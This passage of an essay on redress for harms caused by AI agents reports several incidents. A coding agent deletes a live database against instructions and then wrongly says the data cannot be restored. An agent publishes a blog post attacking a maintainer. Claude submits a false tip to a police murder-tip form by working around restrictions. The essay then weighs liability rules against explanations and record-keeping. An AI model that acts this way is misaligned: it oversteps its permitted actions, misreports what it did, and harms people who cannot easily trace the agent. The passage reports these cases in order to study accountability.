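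A few months later the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced new safeguards.

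A dispute from February 2026 shows how much harder contesting an agent's actions is for somebody who isn't a customer. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used charting software, rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him by name. From the post and the public record of the rejected contribution, Shambaugh knew what the agent had done and could guess why, but he did not know who was running it. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously.

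These disputes are not representative. Fowler writes for a national newspaper and Lemkin has a large online following, so companies had good reason to respond quickly. Someone without an audience might have dealt only with the support agent.

### The tip to Philadelphia police

Unlike all these people, the Philadelphia police did not know that anything had happened. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages was a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case.

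Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. The police then searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

For those 81 days, the police website had a record of the message but nothing that showed what had caused it. A right to an explanation would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to explain. People needed to know who had sent the tip, and only Anthropic could connect it to its model. If the tip had reached a detective, a label reading "submitted by an AI system" would have been more useful than any account of the model's reasoning.

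Anthropic's explanation came later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such incidents into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation may help Anthropic change its training, which it says it is doing, but the police could use little of it to get a remedy.

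Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved, but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders can't easily check the assessment. The company that ran the model also found the incidents, judged how serious they were and decided how much to publish.

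### Whether liability reduces the need for explanation

According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a British business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate the customers affected.

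In one example, the CMA advises businesses that use an agent to process refunds to have someone with appropriate experience regularly check whether its decisions reflect the customer's request and the relevant time limits. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions. A reviewer who compared a sample of refusals with the original orders could find the toaster error without waiting for the kettle customer to complain.

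Comparing the agent to an employee also changes what the customer has to prove. If a shop assistant misreads a date, the customer can show the receipt without having to explain why the assistant made the mistake. The kettle customer can likewise show her order confirmation. For a simple claim like this, clear liability reduces the need for an explanation, as it did for Moffatt.

It doesn't remove the need to discover the error, though. Suppose a wrongful refusal saves a shop £20, and a share $p$ of the customers affected get it corrected. If the shop then has to pay $m$ times the refund, refusing wrongly stops being profitable when

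$$p \times m \geq 1$$

If one customer in 20 succeeds, the shop would have to pay 20 times the refund, or £400. If a clear record of the date raised the success rate to one in five, £100 would be enough. This ignores the cost of handling complaints and the damage to the shop's reputation. Information therefore makes liability more effective, because a smaller penalty works when more people can tell that something went wrong. A large fine from a regulator could replace many individual claims, but regulators also depend on complaints and records to learn about problems.

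Businesses may need explanations more once they are liable for their agents' mistakes. A shop that has to pay for a mistake will want to know what caused it, so that it can fix the agent or recover the money from the supplier. However, a log that helps the shop find an error can also help a customer prove it, so a business expecting claims might prefer to keep fewer records. Liability alone may not get businesses to keep adequate logs, which is a good argument for separate rules on keeping them.

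The CMA's guidance also covers only how businesses treat their customers. The Philadelphia police had bought nothing from Anthropic, and Shambaugh was dealing with an unidentified operator rather than a company. Liability does little for people in that position until they can find out who is responsible. *Agentic AI and consumers* suggests that secure digital identity, with reliable ways to verify who has authorised an agent to act, could make accountability clearer and redress more effective. For someone like Shambaugh, knowing who ran the agent would probably be more useful than an explanation of why it wrote the post.
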